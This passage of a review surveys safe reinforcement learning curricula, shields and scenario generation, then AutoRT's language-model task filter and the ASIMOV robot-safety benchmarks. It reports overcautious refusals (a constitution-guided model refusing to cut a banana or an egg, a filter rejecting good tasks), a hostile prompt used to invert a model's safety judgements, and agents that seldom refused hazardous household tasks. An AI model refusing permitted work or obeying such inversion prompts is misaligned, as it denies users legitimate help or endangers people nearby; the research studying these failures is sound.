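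In the main comparison, the optimised curriculum cut training failures by a factor of nearly 800 compared with training without a teacher, but its learners failed slightly more often in the test. If that difference is real, it would take about 47,000 landings, at 2.6 extra failures per 100, to cancel out the training failures avoided. But it may be noise. When Turchetta and colleagues repeated the whole procedure three times, the optimised curriculum averaged 89.2 per cent success and training without a teacher averaged 88.5 per cent. With noisy sensors or a smaller network, training without a teacher did better in the repeats by two to three percentage points.

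The last four rows show results for learners the curriculum wasn't designed for. The teacher had optimised it for learners with accurate sensors and a larger network, but it still prevented nearly all training failures for learners with noisy sensors or a smaller network. In the test with noisy sensors, the teacher itself had accurate measurements, as it realistically could in a laboratory where cameras track a robot more precisely than the robot can track itself.

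Transfer matters because finding a curriculum takes a lot of training. In Frozen Lake, the teacher trained 30 learners for 110,000 steps each, or 3.3 million steps in total. Ten of them had random rules, and 20 had rules that the search selected. Lunar Lander needed more learners because its results vary so much between them. The teacher tried 14 curricula on ten learners each, for a total of 140.

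If those 140 learners failed about as often as the protected learners in the main comparison, the whole search caused between 140 and 480 training failures, fewer than one unprotected learner did. This estimate excludes any failures that occurred when the search measured each learner's final return in the original environment, without the teacher. CISR's general design includes a protected way of testing learners, but the experiments didn't use it for these final measurements. For a physical robot, Turchetta and colleagues suggest finding the curriculum in simulation first.

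### Learning the reset

CISR assumes that the rescue mechanism already exists. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains one along with the learner. The method alternates between a *forward policy*, which tries to do the task, and a *reset policy*, which tries to return everything to the starting state. This is like the reverse version of Alice and Bob's game, except that the reset policy can also stop the forward policy.

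Before the forward policy takes an action a in state s, the program computes Q_reset(s, a), the return that the reset policy expects if it has to take over afterwards. The action goes ahead only if

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

If the reset policy receives a reward of 1 for a successful reset and 0 otherwise, Q_reset is the estimated probability of returning to the starting state. When this value is too low, the program cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy also fails, a person has to reset the environment. As the reset policy improves, the forward policy can move farther from the starting state.

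In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. A simulated arm learned to push a puck about as well as with ordinary training, using half as many manual resets. A simulated running robot on a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as with ordinary training and earned a higher reward. The arm and the running robot had five runs per experiment, and their figures are medians of only the runs that solved the task, so they may overstate typical performance.

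The method also produced a curriculum without a separate generator. For putting a peg in a hole, Eysenbach and colleagues made removing the peg the forward task and inserting it the reset task. At first the program stopped the removal almost immediately, so the reset policy had to move the peg only a short distance. As the reset policy improved, it started with the peg progressively further from the hole. Florensa and colleagues' reverse curriculum has the same effect but needs a simulator that can place the robot in any state.

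The weakness, according to Eysenbach and colleagues, is that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a manual reset. The method therefore can't be the only protection against a fatal accident. Their experiments also counted all manual resets equally, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. An agent can also do harm and still reset successfully. If the program checks only the robot's position, a robot that hits someone and then drives back to its starting corner counts as fully reset.

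### Changing the limit

A curriculum can also change how much harm the learner may do, without interfering with its movements. In *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) start with a strict limit on harm and gradually relax it, which they call *simmering*. The learner's state also includes its remaining *safety budget*, which is the limit minus the harm done so far. If it has used 7 units of a budget of 10, it can take a longer route to stay within the remaining 3.

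In experiments on six simulated robot tasks, the cost limit rose from 10 to 25 in steps of 5 during training. The average cost per step over training was 22 to 30 per cent lower than with the same Lagrangian method at a fixed limit. Final returns were mostly similar, although one robot car's return fell from 27.5 to 24.0. Learning took more data, and some of the reduction in cost follows directly from the lower limit for much of the training.

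For the simpler task of swinging up a pendulum, Sootla and colleagues let a program adjust the budget. It lowers the budget when costs are too high and raises it when the learner is well within the limit. This reduced violations, but not the initial burst before the learner knew what was dangerous. They say their approach can't avoid that burst without further assumptions about the environment. They recommend their method for new tasks about which little is known, and CISR where a curriculum can transfer from another task. The two methods could also be combined, because simmering has no resets of its own.

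### A safety filter for a quadrotor

*Safe Curriculum Learning for Linear Systems with Parametric Unknowns* (De Buysscher, Pollack and van Kampen, 2022) combines a staged curriculum with a safety filter for a simulated four-rotor drone. The learner first controls the direction the drone points, then adds sideways tilt, forward tilt and altitude. A conventional controller handles whatever the learner hasn't taken over yet. Tilting by more than 30 degrees counts as a crash.

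Before allowing an action, the filter looks for a backup policy that can keep the drone within the limit while bringing it back near a state it has already visited. It predicts the drone's motion using a model estimated from flight data. With the curriculum alone, the drone still went past 30 degrees while learning to control its tilt. With the filter on, it stayed within the limit but learned less efficiently.

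The filter can't work until it has enough data for its first model. In a test with masses on springs, that took 5.8 seconds, during which nothing protected the system. The computation was also slow. Forty seconds of simulated flight took more than three hours on a 2013 laptop, even with a simplified, linear model. A real drone would need a backup policy in a fraction of a second.

### Recent work on shields and recovery

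Recent research often uses the term *shield* for a safety filter that estimates the risk of each action using a model of the environment. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that computes the shield before training starts and removes risky actions from the learner's choices. In a grid world with lava, shielded learners had only a few violations and reached a high reward early. An unshielded learner also earned a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training.

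That shield needs a model of the environment in advance. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates a model from the learner's experience and updates the shield every 1,000 episodes. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) sets out what a shield can guarantee with different amounts of knowledge. Its system trains a backup policy to be as safe as possible. It lets the learner act only if, were the backup policy to take over afterwards, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state would be below a small threshold. For a total risk of 5 per cent over 200 steps, the threshold could be 0.025 per cent per step.

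If the system knows exactly how the environment behaves, the method makes training safe from the first episode. If it has to learn a model, the safety guarantee is statistical. For the case with no model, Goodall and Belardinelli prove only that the method converges, which doesn't protect the agent in early episodes. Their theory and the results from *Leave no Trace* and simmering support the same conclusion, that protecting the agent from the start requires some knowledge from outside the training run.

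*SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) examines a side effect of rescues. If a recovery controller takes over for thirty steps, a standard algorithm such as PPO treats those steps as the learner's own actions, which distorts its updates. *SafeExplorer* updates the policy only on the steps the learner chose, but evaluates them by the return of the whole episode. CISR mostly avoids this problem because each rescue is part of the modified environment and takes only one step.

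*SafeExplorer* also has a curriculum. Its recovery controller takes over when the robot moves too far from a normal posture, and the permitted distance grows during training. On three simulated walking and running robots, learners had 255, 43 and 21 times fewer falls than with plain PPO, and matched or exceeded its final reward. On the second robot, 8.7 per cent of rescues ended in a fall, but all ten runs still reached the target score. None of the five main comparison methods reached it in any run. However, these results depend on a recovery controller that is already available and stays on after training. CISR is for safeguards that have to be removed, such as the cameras and equipment in a laboratory.

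### Safeguards for generated tasks

A safeguard of this kind can protect the learner even if the generator doesn't measure harm. In the corridor example, Goal GAN keeps sending the robot to a goal behind a hazardous patch because the robot can reach it. Trigger states around the patch stop the robot from crossing it. If there is no other route, every attempt fails, the goal gets a label of 0 and the generator stops proposing it, as it does with a goal inside a wall.

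The same safeguard would help PAIRED, which rewards its generator when a second agent outperforms the learner. If both agents practise with the safeguard, neither can take the shortcut through the hazard, so the generator gains nothing by putting such shortcuts in its mazes. This would serve the same purpose as a safety constraint on the second agent, without relying on that agent's training.

But the safeguard has to work in every task the generator can create. Trigger states drawn for one maze are useless if the next maze has its hazard somewhere else. In a simulator, a program can compute new ones from the map, but on a real floor someone has to know where the hazards are. A generator that adds new objects can also create dangers the designer never considered. If it adds a glass to the table, for example, the safeguard has to trigger before the robot arm lets go of the glass, because moving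 the arm back one step after the drop doesn't help.

*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) addresses part of this problem with one shield for a family of environments that differ in some unknown quantities. The learner can train in a different environment each episode, as long as the shield's assumptions hold in all of them. The method bounds the total risk by multiplying the risk allowed per episode by the number of episodes. With a risk of 0.01 per cent per episode, the bound is 10 per cent after 1,000 episodes and 100 per cent after 10,000, at which point it guarantees nothing. Long curricula would therefore need a very strict risk limit on each task.

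A generator may also find gaps in the safeguard. PAIRED, for example, would build more mazes like any in which the second agent evaded the triggers and outscored the learner. This would be a useful way to test the safeguard in a simulator before anyone relies on it, but it would lead to repeated accidents on a real robot. Turchetta and colleagues left combining interventions with task generators to future research. Limiting which tasks the generator may set, as SCG does, could reduce how often the safeguard has to act.

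## Scenario generation: dangerous tasks made on purpose in simulation

A safeguard like CISR's protects the learner while it practises, but a crash in a simulator damages nothing. Some researchers therefore generate the simulated tasks on which the learner is most likely to fail, so that it fails in simulation rather than later. Like Safe Curriculum Generation, these methods use harm as a criterion for generating tasks, but they favour harmful tasks instead of avoiding them.

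Ordinary practice provides too few failures once the learner is competent. Liu and Feng (2024) describe this problem for self-driving cars in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. If a simulated car crashes once in 10,000 trips, it gets only about ten crashes to learn from in 100,000 trips, and fewer as it improves.

### Genetic curricula

*Robust Reinforcement Learning via Genetic Curriculum* (Song and Schneider, 2022) introduced an early method of this kind. Each scenario is a list of numbers, such as the sizes of the obstacles along a track or the time when a motor loses power. The program creates 100 random scenarios, tests the current policy on them and keeps the ones the policy fails. It makes new scenarios by swapping sections between pairs of failed ones, and sometimes inserts a random section. Shorter lists are more likely to be chosen for these pairs, which helps remove details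 unrelated to the failure. The agent trains on the collected failures, and the cycle repeats with the updated policy.

On an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, learners failed 4.0 per cent of the time with this method and 10.2 per cent with ordinary training. In a version of Lunar Lander whose engines could lose power, the failure rate was 0.6 per cent with the method and 5.2 per cent with ordinary training. The average reward rose by less than 5 per cent in both cases, so most of the improvement would not have been visible from reward alone.

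Failed scenarios aren't enough by themselves. When Song and Schneider filled the walker's curriculum with random scenarios it had failed, its failure rate was 24.5 per cent, much higher than with ordinary training. Swapping sections produces scenarios that resemble each other, which probably helps a skill learned on one carry over to the next. A curriculum with only one failed scenario at a time led to a failure rate of 33.3 per cent, so the learner also needs variety.

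### What a "probably approximately safe" guarantee means

Training on failures doesn't tell us how often the learner will still fail. A *probably approximately safe* guarantee puts a limit on this:

with confidence at least 1 − δ, P(failure) ≤ ε for scenarios drawn from a stated distribution

"Approximately" refers to ε, the failure rate that may remain. "Probably" refers to δ, the largest acceptable chance that the test gives a wrong answer.

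The simplest case is a policy that completes n independent trials without failing. If its true failure probability were above ε, the chance of this happening would be less than (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting that equal to δ gives

ε = 1 − δ^(1/n)

With 300 trials and δ = 0.05, ε is just under 0.01, so a policy that fails more than 1 per cent of the time has at most about a 5 per cent chance of passing. Lowering the failure limit to 1 in 10,000 with the same δ would take about 30,000 trials without a failure. Testing several policies makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If a developer tests ten different policies that each fail 1 per cent of the time, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one passes.

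The guarantee holds only for the distribution that produced the trials. Suppose a robot never fails on dry floors and always fails on wet ones, and 0.5 per cent of the test scenarios have wet floors. It has a 22 per cent chance of passing all 300 trials, and if it does, the 1 per cent limit on its failure rate is correct for those scenarios. If the robot then moves to a building where 20 per cent of the floors are wet, it fails 20 per cent of the time.

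A limit on the failure probability can still be useful after a small change in the distribution. If the failure probability was at most ε in the test and no scenario has become more than c times as likely, it is now at most cε. Wet floors have become 40 times as likely here, so the limit rises from 1 to 40 per cent, which is too high to be useful. If the new building has stairs and the test had none, no such c exists and the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also fails if the robot keeps training, because the trials tested the old policy.

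### Practising between two boundaries

*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) uses such estimates to choose what the learner practises.

The learner first trains as usual, using images of its environment. Meanwhile, a second network, a *variational autoencoder*, learns to compress each image into a short list of numbers and to reconstruct the image from them. Each list is a point in a *latent space*. Training penalises the network if its points deviate too far from a bell-shaped distribution. This tends to place similar images close together, so a point between those of two familiar images should also decode to a plausible image.

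The program then runs the trained policy 1,000 times and labels each run safe or unsafe. It labels whole runs because some rules, such as a limit on average speed, can't be checked from a single state. From these runs it fits two boundaries in the latent space, called *barrier certificates*. Each is a linear function

B(z) = w·z + b

where z is a point in the latent space, and w and b are numbers that the program adjusts. A state counts as safe if B(z) is at least 0. The cautious boundary starts around the learner's starting states, which the method assumes are safe, and expands through states from safe runs. The generous boundary starts with almost the whole space inside it and shrinks.

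States inside the generous boundary but outside the cautious one are *tentatively unsafe*. For example, suppose the latent space for CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, contained only the pole's angle. If the cautious boundary were at 5 degrees and the generous one at 12, angles between 5 and 12 degrees would be tentatively unsafe.

In the second phase, the program finds the starting states that led to tentatively unsafe states or their close neighbours, and the learner continues training from those starting states. The program picks among them with equal probability and doesn't rank them by difficulty, so the only ordering is that ordinary practice comes before risky practice. Prashant and Easwaran also describe placing the learner directly in a tentatively unsafe state, but this requires an expert and a highly configurable simulator.

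The number of unsafe runs determines the failure limit:

ε = (m + √(2m·ln(1/δ))) / N, with m = k + d − 1

N is the number of runs, k is the number that broke the safety rule, and d is the number of adjustable values in the boundary. With N = 1,000, δ = 0.001, k = 50 and d = 11, ε is about 0.089, although only 5 per cent of the runs were unsafe. ε is higher than 5 per cent partly because the program fits the boundary to the same runs it uses for the test.

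The experiments used CartPole and the simulated ant. Each learner trained in the ordinary way for 100,000 episodes and then for 100,000 more with one of several methods. The table gives the estimated range for the probability of breaking the safety rule, and the average reward on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Second phase | Ant: violations (%) | Ant: reward | CartPole: violations (%) | CartPole: reward |
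|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it began | 11–41 | 0.62 | 21–48 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary training | 20–45 | 0.81 | 21–43 | 0.91 |
| Genetic curriculum | 14–45 | 0.90 | 6–24 | 0.93 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 9–24 | 0.96 | 10–19 | 0.95 |
| Tentatively unsafe states | 9–18 | 0.94 | 10–15 | 0.96 |

Practice on tentatively unsafe states gave the lowest upper figure in both environments, with nearly the highest reward. Its lead over curriculum adversarial training, in which an adversary's disturbances get harder, is small, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs. Prashant and Easwaran treat the lower figure as a lower bound, which is confusing because their formula adds a margin to the observed failure rate. The upper figure is the one to rely on, and a limit of 15 or 18 per cent is far too high for a real robot.

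They also assume that the runs sampled in training are representative of those in deployment, and they call this assumption trivial, but it failed in the wet-floor example. The method also lets the program drop any starting state that turns out to be unsafe. The guarantee then no longer covers that state, even if the robot might start there in real use.

### Near-accidents on the road

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, trained a simulated car on generated near-accidents. Their generator takes a nine-second scene from real traffic and changes the path of another car to make a collision more likely. The learner gains little from a crash it can't avoid, as with PAIRED's impossible mazes, so a rule-based expert that has the other cars' future paths drives through each scene. The scene counts as solvable if the expert doesn't crash and completes at least 85 per cent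 of the route.

Mei and colleagues then trained the generator to prefer solvable scenes. The number of unsolvable ones fell from 606 to 20, or from about 4 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The scenes remained dangerous, since at the closest moment the cars were on average only 0.58 seconds from colliding.

Another network predicts the learner's chance of success, p, in each scene, and the program picks scenes in proportion to 1 − p. A scene with p = 0.2 is picked eight times as often as one with p = 0.9. Without the expert's check, this rule would select impossible scenes most often. Weighting scenes by the learnability score p(1 − p) would exclude them. Training starts with recorded traffic only, and the chance of generating a new dangerous scene rises to 90 per cent by the halfway point.

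The tests used 98 scenes that the learner hadn't trained on, both as recorded and with dangerous traffic.

| Training scenes | Crashes in ordinary traffic (%) | Crashes in dangerous traffic (%) | Route completed in ordinary traffic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65 | 40.31 | 73.69 |
| Dangerous, not checked | 15.95 | 35.77 | 75.73 |
| Dangerous but solvable, random choice | 14.79 | 33.27 | 77.84 |
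| Dangerous but solvable, matched to learner | 11.80 | 31.37 | 79.30 |

The full method cut crashes in ordinary traffic by more than a third compared with recorded traffic alone. The solvability check by itself lowered the crash rate by only 1.2 percentage points, which is less than the variation between runs. The car still drove very badly, crashing in 12 per cent of nine-second scenes.

The results in ordinary traffic are more convincing than those in generated dangerous scenes. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) found that a learner tends to do best on dangerous scenes from the generator it trained with, so testing on those scenes can make the method look better than it is.

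Other driving programs have benefited unevenly. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026), scenes aimed at each program's weaknesses cut the simulated collision rate from 28.0 to 12.2 per cent for one program and from 37.5 to 19.2 per cent for another. Untargeted dangerous scenes also helped the first program but not the second, whose rate was 38.8 per cent. *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports a drop from 52.7 to 28.2 per cent for one program but only from 66.7 to 65.2 per cent for another.

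### Unrealistic scenes, timid drivers and wrong simulators

A generated scenario may be impossible. For example, a point in the latent space might decode to a robot with its leg through the floor. Prashant and Easwaran's main method avoids this by using only starting states the learner has already been in. Mei and colleagues build on real traffic and a model that predicts how cars move. They point out that realism isn't enough, because another car can behave plausibly and still leave the learner no escape.

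The expert's check isn't perfect either. The expert has information about the future, so it may get through scenes that no ordinary driver could. It may also crash where a better driver wouldn't. Song and Schneider instead checked by training a new learner from scratch on scenarios that an already trained learner consistently failed. The new learner solved them, so those failures were avoidable. Finding one policy that solved every scenario was much harder.

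Heavy exposure to danger could also make the learner timid. If it is penalized for crashes it can't avoid, it may drive too cautiously everywhere. In the preprint of *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng warn that a car will be over-cautious if it overestimates how often other road users behave dangerously. One precaution is to mix in ordinary scenes. *Adv-BMT* (2025) uses one generated collision scene for each recorded scene. In Mei and colleagues' experiments, the learners crashed less and completed more of their routes, so they hadn't just learned to hang back.

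An inaccurate simulator is a harder problem, because more simulated trials won't reveal the mistake. If simulated tyres grip better than real ones, for example, the generator looks for failures in the wrong places. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, tested their controllers on a physical cart with a pole and a physical drone. Their method begins with a small region of starting states that are safe according to a mathematical model. It trains the controller there, tests it on new simulated scenarios, and adds any failures to the training set. When a test finds no failures, the controller gets a probably approximately safe guarantee for that region, and the method expands the region.

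The final regions were about 6 times as large for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone as those a purely mathematical method could certify. Curcio and colleagues put only certified or verified controllers on the real machines, where their own controllers outperformed the alternatives even under strong disturbances. This is good evidence that the method works for two well-understood machines, but a busy street is much harder to simulate. Real trials are also expensive, and 30 flights without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 9.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

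### When both policies can be used

Training on dangerous tasks is compatible with avoiding danger in the real world if those tasks stay in simulation. The learner can fail as often as necessary in an isolated simulator, then move to a real machine with a safety filter or a rescue system. Constraint violation regret would have to be counted separately in the simulator and on the real machine, because a curriculum of generated crashes would score very badly in the simulator even if it prevented every crash on the road.

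In a simulator, dangerous tasks could also come after the low-risk ones that Safe Curriculum Generation starts with. Prashant and Easwaran already begin with ordinary practice, as do Mei and colleagues.

The two policies conflict when no adequate simulator exists and the learner has to practise on the real machine.

Even in a good simulator, the generator searches only for what the program defines as failure. If the program counts a trip as a success whenever the car arrives, the generator won't prioritize repeating a scene in which the car clips a cyclist on the way.

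## AutoRT: screening the tasks a language model proposes for real robots

Google DeepMind's AutoRT used language models to propose tasks for real robots, which attempted them around people in four office buildings. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi et al., 2024) reports that 53 robots made about 77,000 attempts over seven months, with more than 20 robots running at once at the busiest times. A bad task could hurt someone, so a language model checked each proposed task against a list of written rules and rejected bad ones before a robot tried them.

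AutoRT's robots made recordings for *imitation learning*, which trains a model to copy recorded actions. AutoRT didn't use reinforcement learning, so it is relevant here only as an example of how to generate and screen tasks.

### One task from start to finish

Each episode starts with the robot driving to a place with objects it might handle. The program also chooses whether a remote operator, a simple script for picking things up, or RT-2 will control the arm for that episode. RT-2 is a trained model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements.

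In the paper's main example, the program has selected remote control. A vision-language model describes the camera image in text and lists five objects: soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge. A language model then uses this text and the rules to propose tasks. Because a person will control the arm, the prompt excludes "boring pick and place" and specifies complex, precise movements.

A language model checks the list using a second prompt. For each task, it either names a suitable way to control the arm or rejects the task and gives a reason. Here it assigns two tasks to the human operator and two to RT-2, and rejects the fifth because the robot has only one arm. The program picks one of the operator's two tasks at random, and the operator checks that it makes sense and carries it out. The program then scores how different the recording looks from earlier ones, and the robot goes on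 to its next episode.

This loop takes no account of how well the robot is doing, whereas Goal GAN and most of the later generators choose tasks by the learner's results. Ahn and colleagues wanted variety, and they got over 6,650 different instructions. Most attempts failed:

| Control of the arm | Attempts | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 73,293 | 21 |
| Human operator | 3,060 | 82 |
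| RT-2 | 936 | 4.7 |

To check that the recordings were useful, Ahn and colleagues trained RT-1, an earlier robot model, further on an equal mixture of its original data and AutoRT's. Afterward, it succeeded at picking things up from different heights in 3 of 24 attempts, up from 0, and at wiping in 3 of 10, up from 1. These are small gains from very small tests, which were meant only as a sanity check.

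### The robot constitution

Ahn and colleagues call their rules a *robot constitution*. The name comes from Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticises its own answers using written principles. The rules fall into four groups.

The foundational rules adapt Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The robot may not injure a human, must protect itself and must obey orders, in that order of priority. Ahn and colleagues moved self-protection above obedience, reversing Asimov's order, because people might ask for tasks that would endanger the robots. They also removed the duty not to let people come to harm through inaction, because these robots have limited abilities.

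The safety rules forbid tasks that involve living things, sharp objects or electrical objects. The embodiment rules describe the robot's physical limits. The robot can't lift anything heavier than a book or do a job that takes two arms. The last group has one rule, which lets a user steer the tasks with a request such as "collect gardening tasks".

AutoRT includes the constitution in both the prompt for generating tasks and the prompt for filtering them. Its inclusion in the generation prompt should lead the language model to propose fewer bad tasks. In the filtering prompt's examples, "pick person" breaks the rule against injury, and "peel the banana" breaks the rule against tasks that need two arms.

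Most of these rules ban a whole category of tasks, which is easier for the model to apply than judging how risky each task is. But the robot never practises with scissors, even when it could do so safely. Categories also leave gaps. Ahn and colleagues say the safety rules cover fragile objects, but none of the rules they print mentions fragility, so moving a wine glass would break no explicit rule.

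### How many proposed tasks were acceptable

With the constitution in its prompt, the language model proposed 259 tasks for a sample of 64 scenes. Ahn and colleagues judged 228 of them (88 per cent) acceptable. The filter passed 214 tasks, of which 200 (93 per cent) were acceptable.

The filter rejected only 17 of the 31 unsuitable tasks, or 55 per cent. The other 14 were all meant for remote control, and the human operators refused them. The filter also rejected 28 good tasks, which matters little here because the model can always write more. A task counted as acceptable only if it was both safe and feasible, so some of the 31 may have been impossible rather than dangerous.

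Ahn and colleagues set up a harder test with five scenes containing things the robot shouldn't touch, including lifelike toy animals, sharp objects and people. They tried three prompts for writing tasks. One included the constitution, one had no rules, and one asked for unsafe tasks, with examples such as poking a person with a pen. They tested each prompt with no filter, a filter without the constitution and a filter with it. The table shows how many of the remaining tasks were acceptable.

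| Prompt for writing tasks | No filter | Filter without constitution | Filter with constitution | Unsuitable tasks caught by filter with constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for unsafe tasks | 13 of 49 (27%) | 11 of 43 (26%) | 13 of 15 (87%) | 34 of 36 |
| No rules | 9 of 50 (18%) | 5 of 34 (15%) | 8 of 14 (57%) | 35 of 41 |
| Constitution | 35 of 50 (70%) | 26 of 39 (67%) | 25 of 30 (83%) | 10 of 15 |

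(The paper prints the last figure as 26 of 39, but its other counts imply 10 of 15, which is the same percentage.)

Written rules clearly helped both in generating tasks and in filtering them. Without rules, the filter was useless because it rejected acceptable tasks about as often as unsuitable ones. The generation prompt with no rules did no better than the one that asked for unsafe tasks, so a scene full of dangerous objects is enough to produce bad tasks, even without a malicious prompt.

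Including the constitution in both the first prompt and the filter left 25 acceptable tasks, compared with 13 and 8 when only the filter had it, but one in six of the tasks that passed was still unsuitable. The filter caught a smaller share of bad tasks when the first prompt already had the constitution. Bad tasks that get through one check are probably hard to recognise, so checking them against the same rules again helps less than the results on blatant cases suggest.

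### Safeguards outside the language model

Ahn and colleagues say plainly that language models have no guarantees on safety, even with a good prompt. AutoRT therefore also had several safeguards that didn't depend on one:

- A robot paused if the force on its joints exceeded a threshold.
- Anyone supervising could disconnect a robot with a physical emergency stop button.
- At least one person had to keep all the robots in sight, unless a barrier surrounded the work area. One person supervised three to five moving robots, or up to eight stationary ones.
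- Staff removed objects that were unsafe for a robot to handle.
- Human operators checked each task before demonstrating it.
- Each robot had to stay within a fixed area.

Many of these are standard practice in robot research, but Ahn and colleagues considered them necessary. They expected a small percentage of unsafe tasks to pass the filter and concluded that the system needs some human supervision.

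If staff had already cleared away dangerous objects, the filter's 88 per cent result in the ordinary test partly reflects their work. Under the same rules, only 70 per cent of proposals were acceptable when the researchers put such objects back.

A force limit works however the task is worded, so it complements a written check well. But it reacts only after the arm has pushed against something, and a robot can tip over a cup of hot coffee with very little force. Google DeepMind has kept this layered approach in its later robots. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes one layer that reasons about common-sense dangers and separate low-level systems for jobs such as avoiding collisions.

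### Generated constitutions and the ASIMOV benchmark

A constitution written by people covers only the dangers they think of. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, had models write the rules from examples. The researchers started with ordinary photographs from robots and people at work. A model suggested a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to a table, and an image generator edited the photograph to match. The first model then wrote good and bad instructions for the new scene, and rules to prevent the bad ones. One rule was never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

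A program can combine these rules by adding each one only if it is new and doesn't conflict with the others. It can also *auto-amend* them by having a language model repeatedly generate a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result and rewrite the rule to cover it. For example, Asimov's ban on injuring people would stop a robot from performing surgery, so the amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

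The same process produced the ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether a model's judgements about which instructions are undesirable match people's. Some of its scenes come from the edited photographs and others from hospital reports of real injuries. One question concerns a school caretaker who has just mopped a hallway and might leave without putting up a warning sign. Guessing would score about 50 per cent.

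Sermanet and colleagues also ran the test with a prompt that told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but still obey its constitution. All the scores below are for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Constitution | Normal prompt (%) | Hostile prompt (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 81.5 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
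| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

The best constitution improved the normal score by only about four points. Most of its benefit came under the hostile prompt, which is gentler than a real attack because it includes an instruction to keep following the rules. The model without a constitution also had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, which is a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule. Amending the rules helped many constitutions but made Asimov's worse.

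Sermanet and colleagues argue that people can read and edit a written constitution, which is an advantage over preferences hidden inside a network. But the best constitution is about 300,000 characters long, the length of a short novel. Another, with about 12,500 characters, averaged 82.3 per cent and would be much easier to review.

In live tests, one constitution led the model to object to cutting a banana because it was fragile. The model also refused to cut an egg on the grounds that it was a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues treat the egg case as a moral question that people disagree about. They conclude that no constitution can be perfect and that a robot also needs common sense to interpret it.

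### Later versions and newer models

The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, added videos and questions about a robot's physical limits. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested the leading models of September 2025. Three of the largest identified the likely type of injury in written scenes 92.3 per cent of the time on average. They were worse at predicting the effects of an action. The top models scored 74 per cent on whether an action would make an injury more or less likely, and 66 per cent on how severe the remaining danger would be.

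Videos were harder still, with accuracy at recognising risks 27 per cent lower than on written scenes for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent lower for GPT-5. This matters for a system like AutoRT because a model has to detect a danger in a camera image before it can apply a rule about that danger.

Another test resembled AutoRT's embodiment rules. A model might be told that each arm can lift 10 kilograms, then asked to point to the objects in a picture that the robot can lift safely. Violation rates ranged from 38.6 to 75 per cent, and the models did worst on questions about what a gripper can hold. Longer reasoning helped, especially for smaller models.

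Jindal and colleagues then trained a model on 200 of these picture problems. It learned to list every object, label each as allowed or not, and only then answer. A final stage of reinforcement learning penalised it for pointing at a forbidden object. The trained model had the lowest violation rate of any model tested, and its reasoning was half as long. This is encouraging, although the training problems came from the same process as the test problems.

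Google DeepMind introduced a third version, ASIMOV-Agentic, in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it as a test for a model that plans a job and calls a second model to move the robot. The test measures whether the planner refuses unsafe calls, recognizes whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when unsure. The first two are much like the decisions AutoRT's filter made. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the new planner stopped a humanoid robot when a person came near and resumed work once the area was clear.

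In the model's official description, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind still tells users not to use the planner for safety-critical work, where a malfunction could kill or injure someone. *ARC* (2026) calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model's behaviour without certifying the whole robot or settling what that robot may do at a particular site. This criticism helps *ARC* make the case for its own system, which is meant to fill these gaps, but it seems right.

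A model that recognises danger when asked may still fail to refuse a dangerous job. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents that act in the physical world, describes SafeAgentBench, a 2024 test that gave hazardous household tasks to agents in a simulated home. The most cautious agent, which used GPT-4, refused only 10 per cent of the detailed tasks. The ASIMOV tests used different models, so we can't compare the scores directly, but the gap between them is a good reason to check tasks in a separate step, as AutoRT does.

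### When a harmless-sounding task does harm

Written screening can rule out a dangerous task before anything goes wrong. Safe Curriculum Generation can identify a task as dangerous only after the agent incurs a cost on it, but a language model can reject "pick person" using knowledge from its training. It can also screen tasks involving objects the robot's designers didn't anticipate, which is useful in an office where people leave things lying around. The filters that language models apply to simulated tasks could include the same kind of check.

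However, the filter assesses a task by its intended outcome, and the success rates above imply that about 59,000 of AutoRT's 77,000 attempts failed. Most of these failures were presumably harmless, such as a gripper closing on air. But approving "pick up the cup" gives little information about what happens if the robot knocks the cup over.

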